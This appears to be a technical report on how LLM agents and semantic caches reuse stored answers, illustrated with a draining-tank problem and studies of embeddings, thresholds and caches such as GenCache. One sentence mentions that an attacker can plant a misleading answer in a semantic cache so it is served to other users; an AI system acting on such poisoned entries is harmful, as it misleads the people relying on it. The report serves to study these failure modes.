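# When LLM agents reuse old answers: retrieved solutions and problems whose numbers have changed

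## How agents store solved problems, and how an old answer goes wrong

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue the text it is given, which is called its prompt. An LLM agent uses such a model to work through a task in several steps, usually with tools such as a calculator or a web browser, and often with a memory that outlasts the task. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), lists reasoning, planning, perception, memory and tool use as typical capabilities of an agent. Many agents use their memory to save solved problems and look up similar ones when a new problem arrives.

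This reuse often helps, but it can cause errors when a new problem has the same form as an old one with different numbers. The agent may repeat the old answer, keep some of the old numbers, repeat an old mistake, or apply a method that is invalid for the new numbers.

A school arithmetic problem shows how an old answer can go wrong. Suppose an agent is asked how long a tank holding 240 litres takes to empty if water drains out at 8 litres a minute while a tap adds 3. The tank loses 8 − 3 = 5 litres a minute, so the agent answers 240/5 = 48 minutes and saves the solution. The next problem has a tank holding 350 litres that drains at 12 litres a minute and fills at 5. The right answer is now 350/(12 − 5) = 50 minutes, but an agent that relies too heavily on its memory may answer 48.

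### From a solved problem to the next prompt

When a task ends, an agent can save the full trajectory, which *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines as the sequence of the agent's observations and actions, or it can save just the problem and its finished solution. Hu and colleagues group both under case-based memory, and distinguish them from strategies (general advice) and skills (code that the agent can run). For the tank problem, a strategy might read "subtract the inflow from the outflow before dividing", and a skill would be a short function with three inputs. A stored case would hold the full working, so it is the only one of the three that would contain the old numbers (240, 8, 3 and 48).

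When a new problem arrives, the agent has to find the right case among possibly thousands. Matching exact words would miss many relevant cases because people phrase the same question differently, so agents commonly compare embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar lists. A small, separate model produces the embeddings. For its reasoning cache, *CPU-ARC* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) uses one that turns every text into 768 numbers.

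The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For the embeddings a and b of two texts,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and lists at right angles score 0. With two entries instead of 768, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have the product 12 + 12 = 24 and a length of 5 each, so they score 24/25, or 0.96.

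Similarity search scores each stored problem by its similarity to the new one and takes the closest. *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli, 2025) describes a version that returns every case scoring above a threshold. In both versions, the score compares only the problems and doesn't take into account whether the old answer suits the new problem.

*Capturing LLM Cases for RAG Reuse*, by Yin and Leake, describes a very simple system in which each case holds a question, the model's response, and feedback that is either "correct" or "incorrect". (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means looking up text and adding it to a prompt.) If the response was wrong, the model adds an explanation of why. For each new question, the program retrieves the single nearest case and places it in the prompt as an earlier stretch of conversation, followed by the new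 question. The old case serves as a demonstration, a solved example for the model to work from. After the model answers, the program records the feedback and stores the result.

For the tank, the prompt would start with 240, 8, 3 and 48, and a confirmation that 48 is correct. The new problem's numbers, 350, 12 and 5, would come next. The model would then write its answer with all seven numbers in the prompt.

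### Why designers want reuse

One reason agents store solved problems is to save money. Belcak and colleagues object that language models solve even very common problems from scratch. In their system, a capable model (Claude Opus 4.5 in the tests) reads one solved problem, replaces its particular values with named inputs, and writes a program that reproduces the old answer. When a similar question comes in, similarity search finds the program, a small model picks the new values out of the text, and the program runs on an ordinary processor. Depending on the benchmark, a run cost 16 to 291 times less than a fresh solution by the large model. Writing the program costs 12 to 84 times as much as the original solution. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the savings cover that cost after about 31 reuses.

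Reusing the programs also mostly works when the numbers change. Belcak and colleagues changed only the values in problems that the programs had already answered correctly, and 91 to 99% of the new answers were right. Opus 4.5 both supplied the reference answers and judged the results, so an error it made in both steps could have gone unnoticed. Some systems, called semantic caches, save even more computation by returning a stored answer without computing a new one, which is riskier.

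Accuracy is another reason. Yin and Leake tested six models, all well behind the strongest of 2026, on 1,985 multiple-choice questions in history, science and mathematics. They compared each with its no-memory baseline, the same model's result on the same questions with nothing retrieved. In mathematics, memory raised phi-4 from 78.8% to 90.9% and gpt-4.1-nano from 83.0% to 87.4%. The latter reached 90.7% when the program gave the model a second try at each question it missed and stored only the cases that ended in a right answer. (The score still counted first tries only.)

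The gains were uneven. Only four of the eighteen comparisons between the basic memory and the baseline reached statistical significance, and in science gpt-3.5-turbo fell from 66.9% to 64.3%, though that could be chance. In history, gpt-4.1-nano with the second-try memory got 23 questions right that it had missed alone, but its total rose by only 11, so it must have missed 12 that it had answered correctly alone. This shows that an overall gain can hide new errors, though those 12 could have many causes, and history questions rarely depend on a changed number.

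Designers also want consistency, which Yin and Leake expect memory to provide "by biasing the LLM toward solutions similar to those provided in the past", though they measured only accuracy. This bias helps when the new problem has the same answer as the old one, but otherwise it pulls the model towards a wrong answer. Luo and colleagues describe a pronounced tendency of agents to follow trajectories that succeeded before, which other researchers call experience following. They warn that even a corrected trajectory can lead to errors when the context changes slightly.

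### Reuse without revision

The idea of solving problems from stored cases is older than LLMs. Case-based reasoning, a branch of AI research that took shape in the 1980s, solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and reusing what worked. What may have been its first system, Janet Kolodner's CYRUS at Yale, answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US secretary of state. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, described the method as a cycle of four steps, which writers on LLM agents still use:

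1. Retrieve the most similar case or cases.
2. Reuse the knowledge in them to propose a solution.
3. Revise the proposal: test it, and repair it if it fails.
4. Retain whatever is likely to help with later problems.

A system can reuse an old solution by copying it or adapting it. Aamodt and Plaza consider copying adequate for simple classification, where the differences between the cases do not matter. For other tasks, the system has to adapt the solution, which they say it can do in two ways. In transformational reuse, the system alters the old answer. The tank's volume has grown by a factor of 350/240, which turns 48 minutes into 70, and the net loss has grown from 5 litres a minute to 7, which turns 70 into 50. In derivational reuse, the system repeats the old method with the new numbers, subtracting 5 from 12 and then dividing 350 by 7. Both approaches give 50 minutes, provided that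 the system takes every difference into account.

Revision is a safeguard against reused answers that don't fit the new problem. CHEF, a program that planned cooking recipes, tested each new recipe in an internal model of cooking. If the recipe failed, CHEF explained why, added steps to prevent the failure, and stored the kind of situation that had caused it so that it could predict the problem next time. The tank problem needs only a one-line test. At a net loss of 7 litres a minute, 336 litres drain away in 48 minutes and 14 remain, so 48 is wrong regardless of where it came from.

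The failure in this report's title is therefore reuse without revision. The agent carries something over from the old case without adapting it to all the differences or testing the result. Hatalis and colleagues count fitting the solution to the new problem's constraints as part of revision, while Aamodt and Plaza count adaptation as part of reuse, but the agent skips the same steps under either definition.

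An agent may skip adaptation partly because of how these systems work. Older programs often had separate rules for adapting a retrieved solution. Hatalis and colleagues write the adaptation step of an LLM agent as a single function, in which the language model takes the new problem and the retrieved cases and returns a solution. Yin and Leake likewise tell the model to use the earlier experience and leave the adapting to it. This is flexible, since nobody has to write rules for each kind of problem. But if the model leaves out the adaptation, it still produces a fluent answer, and that answer goes to the user unless the designer has added a separate test.

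### Four wrong answers for one tank

A template T is a problem without its specific values. T(v) is the problem with values v, and f(v) is its correct answer. The agent's memory holds v and f(v), usually with the working that connects them. The new problem is T(w), with new values w, and its correct answer is f(w). Reuse fails when the agent retrieves the old case and gives an answer other than f(w) because of something it took from that case.

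For the tank, T is the question with three blanks, v is (240, 8, 3) and w is (350, 12, 5), so f(v) = 48 and f(w) = 50. Belcak and colleagues use similar notation and a shorter example. The number 196 has 9 positive divisors and 144 has 15, and the reasoning for the two answers differs only in its numbers.

The definition above assumes that the stored answer was right. One of the four forms of error drops that assumption.

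*Value copying* is giving the stored answer although the new values require a different one. The agent answers 48 minutes, which is only two minutes off, so a reader with a rough sense of how long tanks take to drain would not notice. A tank of 480 litres that drains at 16 and fills at 6 also takes 48 minutes, so an agent that merely copied would be right by luck. An experiment can therefore detect copying only if the new values change the answer. Few studies isolate value copying in a model that could easily have recomputed the answer. Strong models can easily recompute the answer to a problem like this one. Without a cache, Opus 4.5 solved 98.5% of the grade-school word problems that Belcak and colleagues gave it.

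*Partial substitution* means recomputing with a mix of new and old values. The agent updates the volume but not the two rates, and gets 350/(8 − 3) = 70 minutes. It has started the transformational route from the previous section but not finished it. Three values allow six mixtures of old and new, which for this pair of tanks give results from about 27 to 117 minutes. The error can be hard to see because the working looks new and the arithmetic is correct.

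An *inherited mistake* is an error that was already in memory. Suppose the agent had ignored the inflow the first time, divided 240 by 8, and saved 30 minutes as the answer. Replaying that method on the new tank gives 350/12, or about 29 minutes. The agent uses every new value the stored method requires and divides correctly. Testing the first answer before storing it would have helped.

An *overextended method* is one that was right for the old problem but fails under the new conditions. The stored formula V/(a − b), for a volume V, an outflow a and an inflow b, gives the emptying time only when a is greater than b. If the two rates are equal, it divides by zero. If the 240-litre tank drains at 3 litres a minute and fills at 8, the formula gives 240/(3 − 8) = −48 minutes, but the tank gains water and never empties. An agent that finds a negative time odd and drops the minus sign gets 48,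 the same answer value copying would have produced, so a wrong answer alone does not always show how the agent reached it.

These last two forms differ in whether the stored solution was right for its own problem. Dividing the volume by the outflow alone is a mistake for the original tank but correct for a tank with no inflow. An agent that stored it for a tank with no inflow and later used it on one with a running tap would be overextending a sound method.

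The four forms call for different remedies. Recomputing with all the new values prevents value copying and partial substitution, but not an inherited mistake or an overextended method. An agent that reruns the stored working still answers 29 minutes in the first case and −48 in the second. When Belcak and colleagues build a program, they address overextension by having the model work out the valid range of each input. Separate ranges would not be enough for the tank, because an outflow of 3 and an inflow of 8 are each possible, and the formula fails because of how they compare.

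### Errors that look similar

An agent can also give an outdated answer from memory when the question has not changed. Luo and colleagues point out that old knowledge often fails without any outward sign, because a text can remain close in meaning to the question long after its content has stopped being true. If an agent has stored a library's closing time and the library then changes its hours, the same question now has a different answer. Deleting old records would help in this case but not with the tank problem, because the stored answer of 48 minutes is still correct for the original tank.

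Retrieving an irrelevant case is a different fault. If the tank question brought back a case about feeding aquarium fish, the similarity search would have failed, and the remedy would be a better search. In the tank example, the search works well. The old problem is about the most useful case the memory could contain, and the error comes after retrieval. The distinction is less clear for overextended methods. Belcak and colleagues call two problems "equirational" if the same reasoning solves both, and a tank that fills faster than it drains is not equirational with one that empties. One could fairly say either that the search should not have returned that case or that the agent should have noticed the condition.

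Finally, a model can repeat an answer from its training data. A well-known puzzle may appear there so often that the model gives the familiar answer even when the numbers have changed. This wrong answer can look identical to one produced by value copying, but it comes from the model's parameters, the internal numbers set during training, and not from a stored case that a person can read, edit or delete. The no-memory baseline helps to tell the two errors apart. If the agent still answers 48 for the new tank when it retrieves nothing, the stored case cannot be the cause. If it answers 50 without the case and repeatedly answers 48 with it, the case is the likely source.

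## Why similarity search overlooks changed numbers

The tank example depends on a question about a 350-litre tank retrieving the stored case of the 240-litre one. It usually would, because embeddings reflect a text's topic and wording much better than its numbers. Two problems that differ only in their numbers therefore tend to have nearly the same embedding. This makes similarity search good at finding a case with the same template, but it gives little indication of whether the change in values matters.

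### A test of numerical detail

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 finance questions in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*. Each original question contained one number and one comparison, such as "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?" (a stock's price divided by its earnings per share). A language model wrote a second version of each question with the comparison reversed, so half the final set asked for values above a threshold and half for values below it. The language model then wrote a right and a wrong answer to every question, which differed only in the number. For the example above, the right answer might give a stock's ratio as 220 and the wrong one as 180.

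The test works like a search through a memory of two texts. A program computes the cosine similarity between the question and each answer, then picks the more similar answer. Accuracy is the share of questions for which it picks the right answer, so random guessing would score 0.5.

The 13 models averaged 0.54, with 0.56 for those built on LLMs and 0.51 for those built on encoders (smaller language models that process text but don't generate it). Deng and colleagues also rewrote the numbers in 17 other formats. The average was 0.62 for decimals such as 0.5, but 0.50 for four-digit whole numbers. For whole numbers from 1 to 999, which include the tank's, it was 0.52. Random guessing on 1,000 questions would score between 0.47 and 0.53 about 95% of the time, and 11 of the 13 models scored in that range.

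Embeddings may contain some information about a number even when the score is near 0.5. For example, a model that always placed the larger number closer to the question would get every "above" question right and every "below" question wrong, and so score 0.5. Deng and colleagues did find markedly higher accuracy on the "above" questions. Their test shows that closeness is a poor guide to whether a number meets a condition, and the stored formula for the tank depends on such a condition.

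### Where the numbers get lost

Deng and colleagues mainly blame how embedding models are trained. The models learn to give similar embeddings to sentences or paragraphs with similar meanings, and a single number seldom affects whether two texts are about the same thing. More training on financial text did not clearly help the one model for which they could make the comparison.

The way models process numbers may add to the problem. A model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it often splits a long number into several. "1,100" can become "1", "," and "100", which obscures its size. Writing numbers out as words avoids much of this splitting, but it raised accuracy only slightly, so splitting can't be the whole cause. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that in 19 of 24 models, the similarity of two random numbers between −1,000 and 1,000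 depended more on how they were written than on how close their values were. The embedding of 999 may therefore be closer to that of 99 than to that of 1,000.

The words around a number also reduce its effect on the embedding. Deng and colleagues embedded the same sentence about a shareholder 1,000 times, changing only the size of the holding from 1 to 1,000. Sentences with neighbouring numbers had similarities close to 1, while the numbers embedded alone were less similar. When they shortened the finance questions to the form "Which number is above 200?", accuracy generally rose.

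A very crude embedding that just counts each word shows how this happens. In "how long a tank holding 240 litres takes to empty if water drains out at 8 litres a minute while a tap adds 3", the word "a" occurs three times, "litres" twice and 19 other words once, so the squared length is 9 + 4 + 19 = 32. Replacing the three numbers with 350, 12 and 5 leaves 29 of those 32 in common, so the cosine similarity is 29/32, or 0.91. Swapping the 8 and the 3 instead leaves the word counts identical, so the similarity is exactly 1, even though the tank now never empties and the stored formula fails.

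Real embeddings take some account of word order. But Krishnan (2025), in *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents*, argues that many models lose much of it because they average the tokens' lists of numbers into one list for the whole text, and the average is the same whatever order the lists are in.

### How reliably a changed problem finds its original

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of retrieval in *MATH-Perturb*, using 279 difficult competition problems. Doctoral students wrote two altered versions of each problem, making as few edits as possible. One version has a simple change, usually to the numbers, that leaves the original method valid, while the other has a hard change, like swapping the two rates in the tank problem, after which that method no longer works. The researchers then used each altered version as a query and ranked all 279 originals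 by their cosine similarity to it.

They scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the right item, averaged over all queries. A perfect search scores 1. If the right item comes first for two queries and fourth for a third, the score is (1 + 1 + 1/4)/3 = 0.75.

The score was 0.995 for simple changes and 0.986 for hard ones. A query whose original doesn't come first contributes at most 1/2, so the original must have come first for at least 276 of the 279 simple changes and at least 271 of the hard ones. Retrieval was almost as accurate when the change broke the original's method. The task was fairly easy because each query had only one closely similar problem among the 279, and a memory full of near-duplicates would be harder to search. But an agent that has solved one similar problem faces much the same task, and the search will return that problem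 whether or not its method still applies.

### Problems that look alike and problems that work alike

Similarity search can also make the opposite error and miss a useful case because it is worded differently. A food bank that has 350 parcels, gives out 12 a day and receives 5 a day will run out after 50 days. The calculation is the same as for the tank, but the two questions share few words.

*MathNet* (Wen, Zainal and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of problems that tests for both errors. One original problem is to find every positive integer n such that, for each divisor d of n, either d + 1 also divides n or d + 1 is prime. The easy equivalent version uses different letters, while the hard one describes a theatre manager arranging n seats in rows. Near-misses keep the phrasing but change the mathematics, here by altering the conditions on the divisors. Even the best embedding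 models ranked the equivalent problem first only about 5% of the time.

Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, used 500 of the problems to search a collection of 117,088 with two embedding models, from the Gemini and Qwen families, and checked which result came first. A near-miss written for the problem being searched came first in 84% of the Gemini searches and 89% of the Qwen searches. An equivalent problem, however it was disguised, came first in only 15% and 10%, respectively. For a problem about when a sum of square roots stays below x, the top result was a copy with "less than" changed to "greater than", at a similarity of 0.860, while an equivalent with renamed variables came fourth at 0.821.

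The equivalents in easy disguise were among the top ten results in 98% of the Gemini searches and 95% of the Qwen searches, but those in hard disguise were there in only 55% and 21%. Searches of an ordinary memory would probably fail less often, because Wen and colleagues deliberately planted the near-misses.

*Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?* (Ye, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 270 pairs of equivalent statements from different branches of mathematics, such as set theory and category theory. The best of six existing models ranked a statement's partner first 25.0% of the time, even though the researchers hadn't planted any near-misses. Training on ordinary and formal versions of the same theorems raised the best result to just 28.9%.

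### Choosing among ten candidates

Since the right problem is often in the top ten, a language model might be able to pick it out. Rashid and Kellis gave three LLMs the original problem and the ten candidates, and told them to choose the one that needs the same technique and to ignore shared wording and numbers. With the Gemini search and the easy disguise, the right problem came first 12.2% of the time and was in the top ten 97.6% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked it first about 62% of the time, closing 58% of the gap between those two figures. With the hard disguise, it closed only 5% of the corresponding gap, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite closed 44%. Some of the improvement may come from recognising famous competition problems, on which the gains tended to be larger.

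Prompting Gemini to reason step by step roughly doubled its improvement on the easy disguise, to about half of the gap, but cut its improvement on the hard disguise from 44% to 23% with one search model and from 41% to 27% with the other. Rashid and Kellis also tried step-by-step prompting with GLM-5.2, but discarded the results because 63% of its responses broke off partway.

The scoring may account for part of the drop on the hard disguise. The ten candidates often include several disguises of the same problem, but only one counts as correct. Rashid and Kellis noticed that Gemini's reasoning sometimes led it to a candidate it called "a direct restatement", and they suggest this as a reason for the drop. An agent could use such a restatement just as well as the candidate counted as correct.

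### The same search on agent records

Rashid and Kellis repeated the search on records from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the fridge. There are six types of task, which act as templates, and the objects and places are the values. The memory held 336 records, and the researchers ran 118 queries with the same two families of embedding model and an older, smaller one called MiniLM. This is how often a correct record came first:

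| What counts as correct | Random pick | Qwen | Gemini | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of task, any object | 16.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 50.0% |
| Same type, different object | 15.3% | 17.8% | 15.3% | 9.3% |
| Same type, different object and place | 14.1% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 6.8% |

The search usually found the right type of task, but mostly by returning a record with the same object or place. Rashid and Kellis emphasise that the bottom row is below chance, but the numbers are small. Qwen had 13 correct results, where random picks would average about 17. The stricter rules also count a record with the right procedure and the same object as a failure, although an agent could easily use it. The top row is more worrying, because about a quarter of the first results from the two stronger models involved a different procedure.

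Choosing among ten candidates worked better on these records than on the harder mathematics. The three LLMs closed 43% to 76% of the gap when the object had to differ. The researchers did not test step-by-step reasoning on these records.

Another approach is to remove the values before embedding. Krishnan had a language model summarise each record without naming its objects, as in "locate item, heat item, store item". When the objects in the query were unfamiliar, the ranking score for these summaries fell by 11%, compared with 29 to 42% for the five other methods. The comparison used only 18 familiar and 18 unfamiliar tasks, and the language model that graded the results often disagreed with people. Still, the result suggests that it may help to ignore specific values during the search.

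### Would better embeddings solve the problem?

Embeddings can be trained to represent numbers better, though this would not necessarily prevent the errors. In *NumColBERT*, Fujimaki and Kato (2026) trained a search model for queries such as "companies with more than one billion dollars in R&D expenditure". Their method gives important numbers more weight and teaches the model to place texts that meet the condition closer to the query. On financial text, a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1 rose from 0.50 to 0.59. On ordinary web searches, the mean reciprocal rank (counting only the top ten) fell from 0.376 to 0.268, but mixing web searches into the training brought it back up to 0.356.

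A number-sensitive search would rank the 240-litre case as a worse match for the 350-litre tank, even though the agent needs the method used in that case. Huang and colleagues found that nearly all models did better on simple changes when they were given the original problem and its solution. A better search would not prevent value copying, partial substitution or inherited mistakes, because the search doesn't cause them. Better embeddings would matter more for a cache that returns stored answers unchanged, where a different number can mean a false hit. They might also prevent some overextended methods, if they could encode that the inflow now exceeds the outflow.

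There is little evidence that better-chosen examples lead to better answers. In a test by Wen and colleagues on 35 problems, GPT-5 solved 77% alone, 75% with a solved example chosen by embeddings, and 87% with one chosen by experts. Gemini 3 Pro solved 89%, 93% and 88% in the same conditions. With standard errors of four to seven points, these differences could easily be due to chance. Rashid and Kellis gave DeepSeek-v4-flash 210 problems with no example, with a misleading look-alike, or with an equivalent problem and its solution. It scored 67 to 70% in each condition. But about 31% of its answers hit a length limit, and on the problems it finished in all three conditions it was right at least 97% of the time, so a better example could hardly have helped.

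In *Experiments on Adaptation-Guided Retrieval in Case-Based Design*, Smyth and Keane argue that the best case to retrieve is generally the one that is easiest to adapt to the new problem. By that standard, the 240-litre case is an excellent match for the 350-litre tank, because the agent only has to replace three numbers and recompute, but a poor match for a tank that fills faster than it drains. The word counts above give the opposite ranking.

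## Caches that return a stored answer without recomputing

A semantic cache sits between the user and the language model. When a question closely resembles an earlier one, the cache returns the stored answer without running the model, so nothing adapts that answer to any values that have changed. If the new values require a different answer, every cache hit is a case of value copying, however capable the model is.

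Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Turn the new question q into an embedding E(q).
2. Find the stored question k whose embedding E(k) is closest.
3. Compare their cosine similarity with a threshold τ.
4. If the similarity is at least τ, return the answer stored with k. Otherwise send q to the model, return its answer, and store both.

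GPTCache, an open-source program from 2023, works this way, and several large cloud platforms offer similar caches. If one of these caches stored "48 minutes" as the answer to the 240-litre tank question, it would probably return the same answer for the 350-litre tank.

### Why no threshold separates right hits from wrong ones

Zhang and colleagues call a hit valid if the stored answer is correct and complete for the new question. Each stored question k then has two sets of questions, the valid ones and the ones that the cache accepts:

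V_k = {q : the answer stored with k is valid for q}

A_k = {q : cos(E(k), E(q)) ≥ τ}

In an ideal cache, A_k and V_k would be identical. A question only in A_k produces a false hit, while one only in V_k produces a needless miss, which adds a model call but does not make the answer wrong.

Validity depends on the stored answer as well as the two questions. If a cache has wrongly stored the Matterhorn as the highest mountain in the Alps (it is Mont Blanc), even an exact repeat of the question produces a false hit, which is an inherited mistake. The 480-litre tank mentioned earlier belongs to V_k by luck, because it also takes 48 minutes.

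Raising τ removes some false hits and adds some needless misses. Suppose that q⁺ is valid, q⁻ is not, and q⁻ is at least as similar to k as q⁺ is. Then any threshold low enough to accept q⁺ also accepts q⁻, so no value of τ removes all the false hits and keeps all the valid ones.

Someone might rephrase the original tank question as "when will a tank of 240 litres be empty if it loses 8 litres a minute and gains 3". The answer is the same, but with the word-count embedding from the previous section, the similarity to the stored question is only 17/√(32 × 23), or 0.63. The 350-litre question, which has a different answer, scores 0.91. A cache with a threshold low enough to accept the rephrasing would therefore also return the wrong answer to the 350-litre question.

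Replacing cosine similarity with a better formula would not solve this. Swapping the 8 and the 3 in the tank question leaves the word counts unchanged, so any rule that uses only the counts must treat the two questions alike. More generally, Zhang and colleagues use information theory to prove that a comparison of two embeddings cannot use information the embedding model has discarded. An attacker can exploit this weakness by planting a misleading answer that the cache later serves to people with similar questions.

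### How often thresholds fail

In *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines*, Merchant, Bhure and colleagues (2026) added a cache to an agent that answers questions about industrial equipment. After the similarity search, a second small model scored each match, and the cache returned a stored answer only if the score was at least 0.92. When one question asked for the tonnage readings of Chillers 6 and 9 in the first week of December 2020, the cache returned an answer about the percentage load of Chiller 6 in June 2020. That match scored 0.97, higher than genuine paraphrases of a single question, which scored from 0.5 to 0.95.

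On 80 test questions, the cache produced 36 hits, 9 of them wrong, and missed 21 of the 48 questions it could have answered. The hits were about 32 times faster than running the agent. Merchant and colleagues conclude that no threshold can fix the problem and propose that a cache match the equipment, sensor and dates exactly.

Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, measured the trade-off on a larger scale, with 60,000 chatbot questions and 150,000 search queries. All the figures below are shares of all requests:

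| Threshold | Chatbot: answered from cache | Chatbot: answered wrongly from cache | Search: answered from cache | Search: answered wrongly from cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

Raising the similarity threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 on the chatbot questions halved both the errors and the hits, so about 7% of hits were wrong at either setting. The true error rates are probably lower, because a human check found many mistakes in the benchmarks' labels for highly similar questions. The errors also include every kind of mismatch, such as confusing pausing a subscription with cancelling it, not just changed numbers.

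Another cache, vCache, learns a separate rule for each stored question from its record of right and wrong matches, and the user sets a maximum error rate. According to *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026), vCache is guaranteed to stay within that rate if it assumes the right kind of curve linking similarity to correctness, and if the questions are independent draws from one unchanging distribution.

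vCache's safeguards also prevented most cache hits in Xin and Abouelseoud's test. Its error rate stayed well below the permitted limit, but it answered at most 3.6% of requests from storage because it needs several observations of each stored question before reusing the answer.

vCache counts a stored answer as correct if it agrees with what the model would say now. *Many Steps into One* (2026) compared a vCache-style cache with reference answers and found that 62 to 92% of the cache's hits were wrong, about the same error rate as the model's own. A guarantee based on agreement with the model limits the copying of old values into problems whose numbers have changed, but it doesn't stop the cache from repeating the model's mistakes.

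### GenCache: storing a program instead of an answer

*Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (Chakraborty, Nath and colleagues, 2025) presents a cache for requests that share a template. In its example, a user tells a shopping agent to "buy 12 AAA batteries from Amazon" and later to "buy a USB-C cable from Amazon". A cache that requires identical text finds no match and calls the model both times, which is slow but safe. GPTCache treats the requests as equivalent and returns the stored actions, so the agent searches for batteries again. The correct response follows the same steps (open Amazon, search for the item, press enter) but searches for the cable.

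Their system, GenCache, stores a program that fills in this form, much like the programs that Belcak and colleagues' cache builds from a single solved problem. GenCache uses several examples and works as follows:

1. *Grouping.* GenCache groups past requests whose prompts and responses are both similar. It compares the responses too because agents' prompts often begin with the same long instructions, which can make unrelated requests look alike.
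2. *Writing.* Once a group has four examples, a language model (GPT-4o in the tests) looks for the pattern that connects prompts to responses. It writes a Python program that finds the item name with a regular expression, a formula for matching text, and inserts it into the response.
3. *Validation.* GenCache runs the program on the same examples, and a language model compares the results with the original responses. If fewer than half match, GenCache tries again with an explanation of what went wrong.
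4. *Reuse.* For a new request, GenCache finds the nearest group, checks that the wording fits the stored pattern, and runs the program. If there is no program or the pattern doesn't fit, the request goes to the model.

Validation on several examples helps prevent a hidden form of value copying, in which the model writes an item from one example directly into the program and the program then returns that item for every request. If the four examples name four different items, such a program matches only one and fails. But the default pass mark is only one half, so a program that gets two of the four wrong can still enter the cache.

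A hit takes about 0.18 seconds, compared with roughly 3.5 seconds for a call to the model.

### What the GenCache comparison measured

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the caches on two sets of 10,000 shopping requests, each with an item and a maximum price. In one set the wording was always the same and only the item and price varied. In the other, the wording varied as well. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, and people checked 5% of them. Wrong answers here are a share of hits:

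| Cache | Values vary: hits | Values vary: wrong | Wording varies too: hits | Wording varies too: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| GPTCache | 90.9% | 100% | 88.7% | 100% |
| GenCache | 97.8% | 2.0% | 83.7% | 7.8% |
| GenCache with feedback | 82.4% | 0.4% | 68.3% | 4.4% |

GPTCache's 100% follows from the design of the test. No request appeared twice, so repeating a stored answer could never be right. It is more informative that GPTCache still accepted 90.9% of requests in which the item and price had changed, even with a strict threshold of 0.95.

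GenCache made different errors. When requests had fixed wording, most errors came from long item descriptions that made poor search terms. When the wording varied, the stored patterns sometimes picked out the wrong words. For the request "want a wireless headphone. need it in black", one program returned "it in black" as the item. This error is closest to an overextended method, because the pattern suited the requests it came from but not a request split across two sentences.

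The version with feedback deletes a program after GPT-4.1 reports a wrong answer, which reduces both errors and hits. Requiring 90% of the examples to match during validation raised hits on the varied wording to 94.8% and lowered the share of wrong hits to about 5%, but it required more model calls early on.

Caching gave mixed results in trials with two agents. An agent that diagnoses faults in cloud computing systems took 40 seconds per incident instead of 53, but 3 of its 298 diagnoses failed because a cache hit led it to the wrong troubleshooting document. A shopping agent saved almost no time (5.02 seconds instead of 5.16). It failed on 5.5% of prompts because a stored program kept choosing the wrong item, and on another 11% because its responses were badly formatted.

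Chakraborty and colleagues recommend GenCache only for repetitive tasks where the agent can undo its actions, such as adding an item to a basket. They warn that it can store an incorrect program and keep producing wrong responses. They also warn that it may fail when a task has many branches, because a few examples will not cover them all.

### A second test of GenCache

*CacheSpec* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reproduced GenCache and GPTCache with a different model, Qwen3-32B, to compare them with its own system. On about 10,000 of the shopping requests, GPTCache again had a hit rate above 90%, but 0.02% of its hits were correct. GenCache had a hit rate of 94.9%, but only 78% of its hits were correct, and three further runs reached at most 83%. The weaker model writing the programs, or the different scoring, may explain part of the gap from the original 98%.

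When the requests were worded in more varied ways, GenCache's fixed text patterns rarely matched them, and its hit rate fell to 0.1%. The cache therefore saved almost no computation, but overall accuracy was still 96.9% because nearly every request went to the model.

CacheSpec keeps the stored program but replaces the text pattern with a small language model (Qwen3-1.7B), which extracts the values from the request. The program runs only if every required value is present and has the right type. On the requests with varied wording, CacheSpec had hits on 98.0% of requests and 96.6% of them were right, while Qwen3-32B got 97.9% right without a cache. A value of the right type can still be wrong, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't catch every error.

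They also found that GPTCache did well on a set of finance questions, where 93.7% of its hits were right, close to the 94.7% that Qwen3-32B achieved by writing a new program each time. Chen and colleagues had expanded this set by rewording existing questions without changing their answers. GPTCache's accuracy therefore depends mostly on whether similar questions in the workload share an answer, which it cannot check.

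### Checking a hit before serving it

Several designs from 2026 use similarity as a first filter and add a check before returning the stored answer, but they differ in what they compare.

*Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (Rathore, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at PayPal that answers business questions. Questions about the number of active users in "Q1 2024" and "Q1 2025" often have a similarity above 0.95, so its cache also compares questions field by field. The measure, region, time period, type of question (such as a lookup or a comparison) and direction (growth or decline) must all match, and the stored answer must be recent enough. If any check fails, the question goes through the full system.

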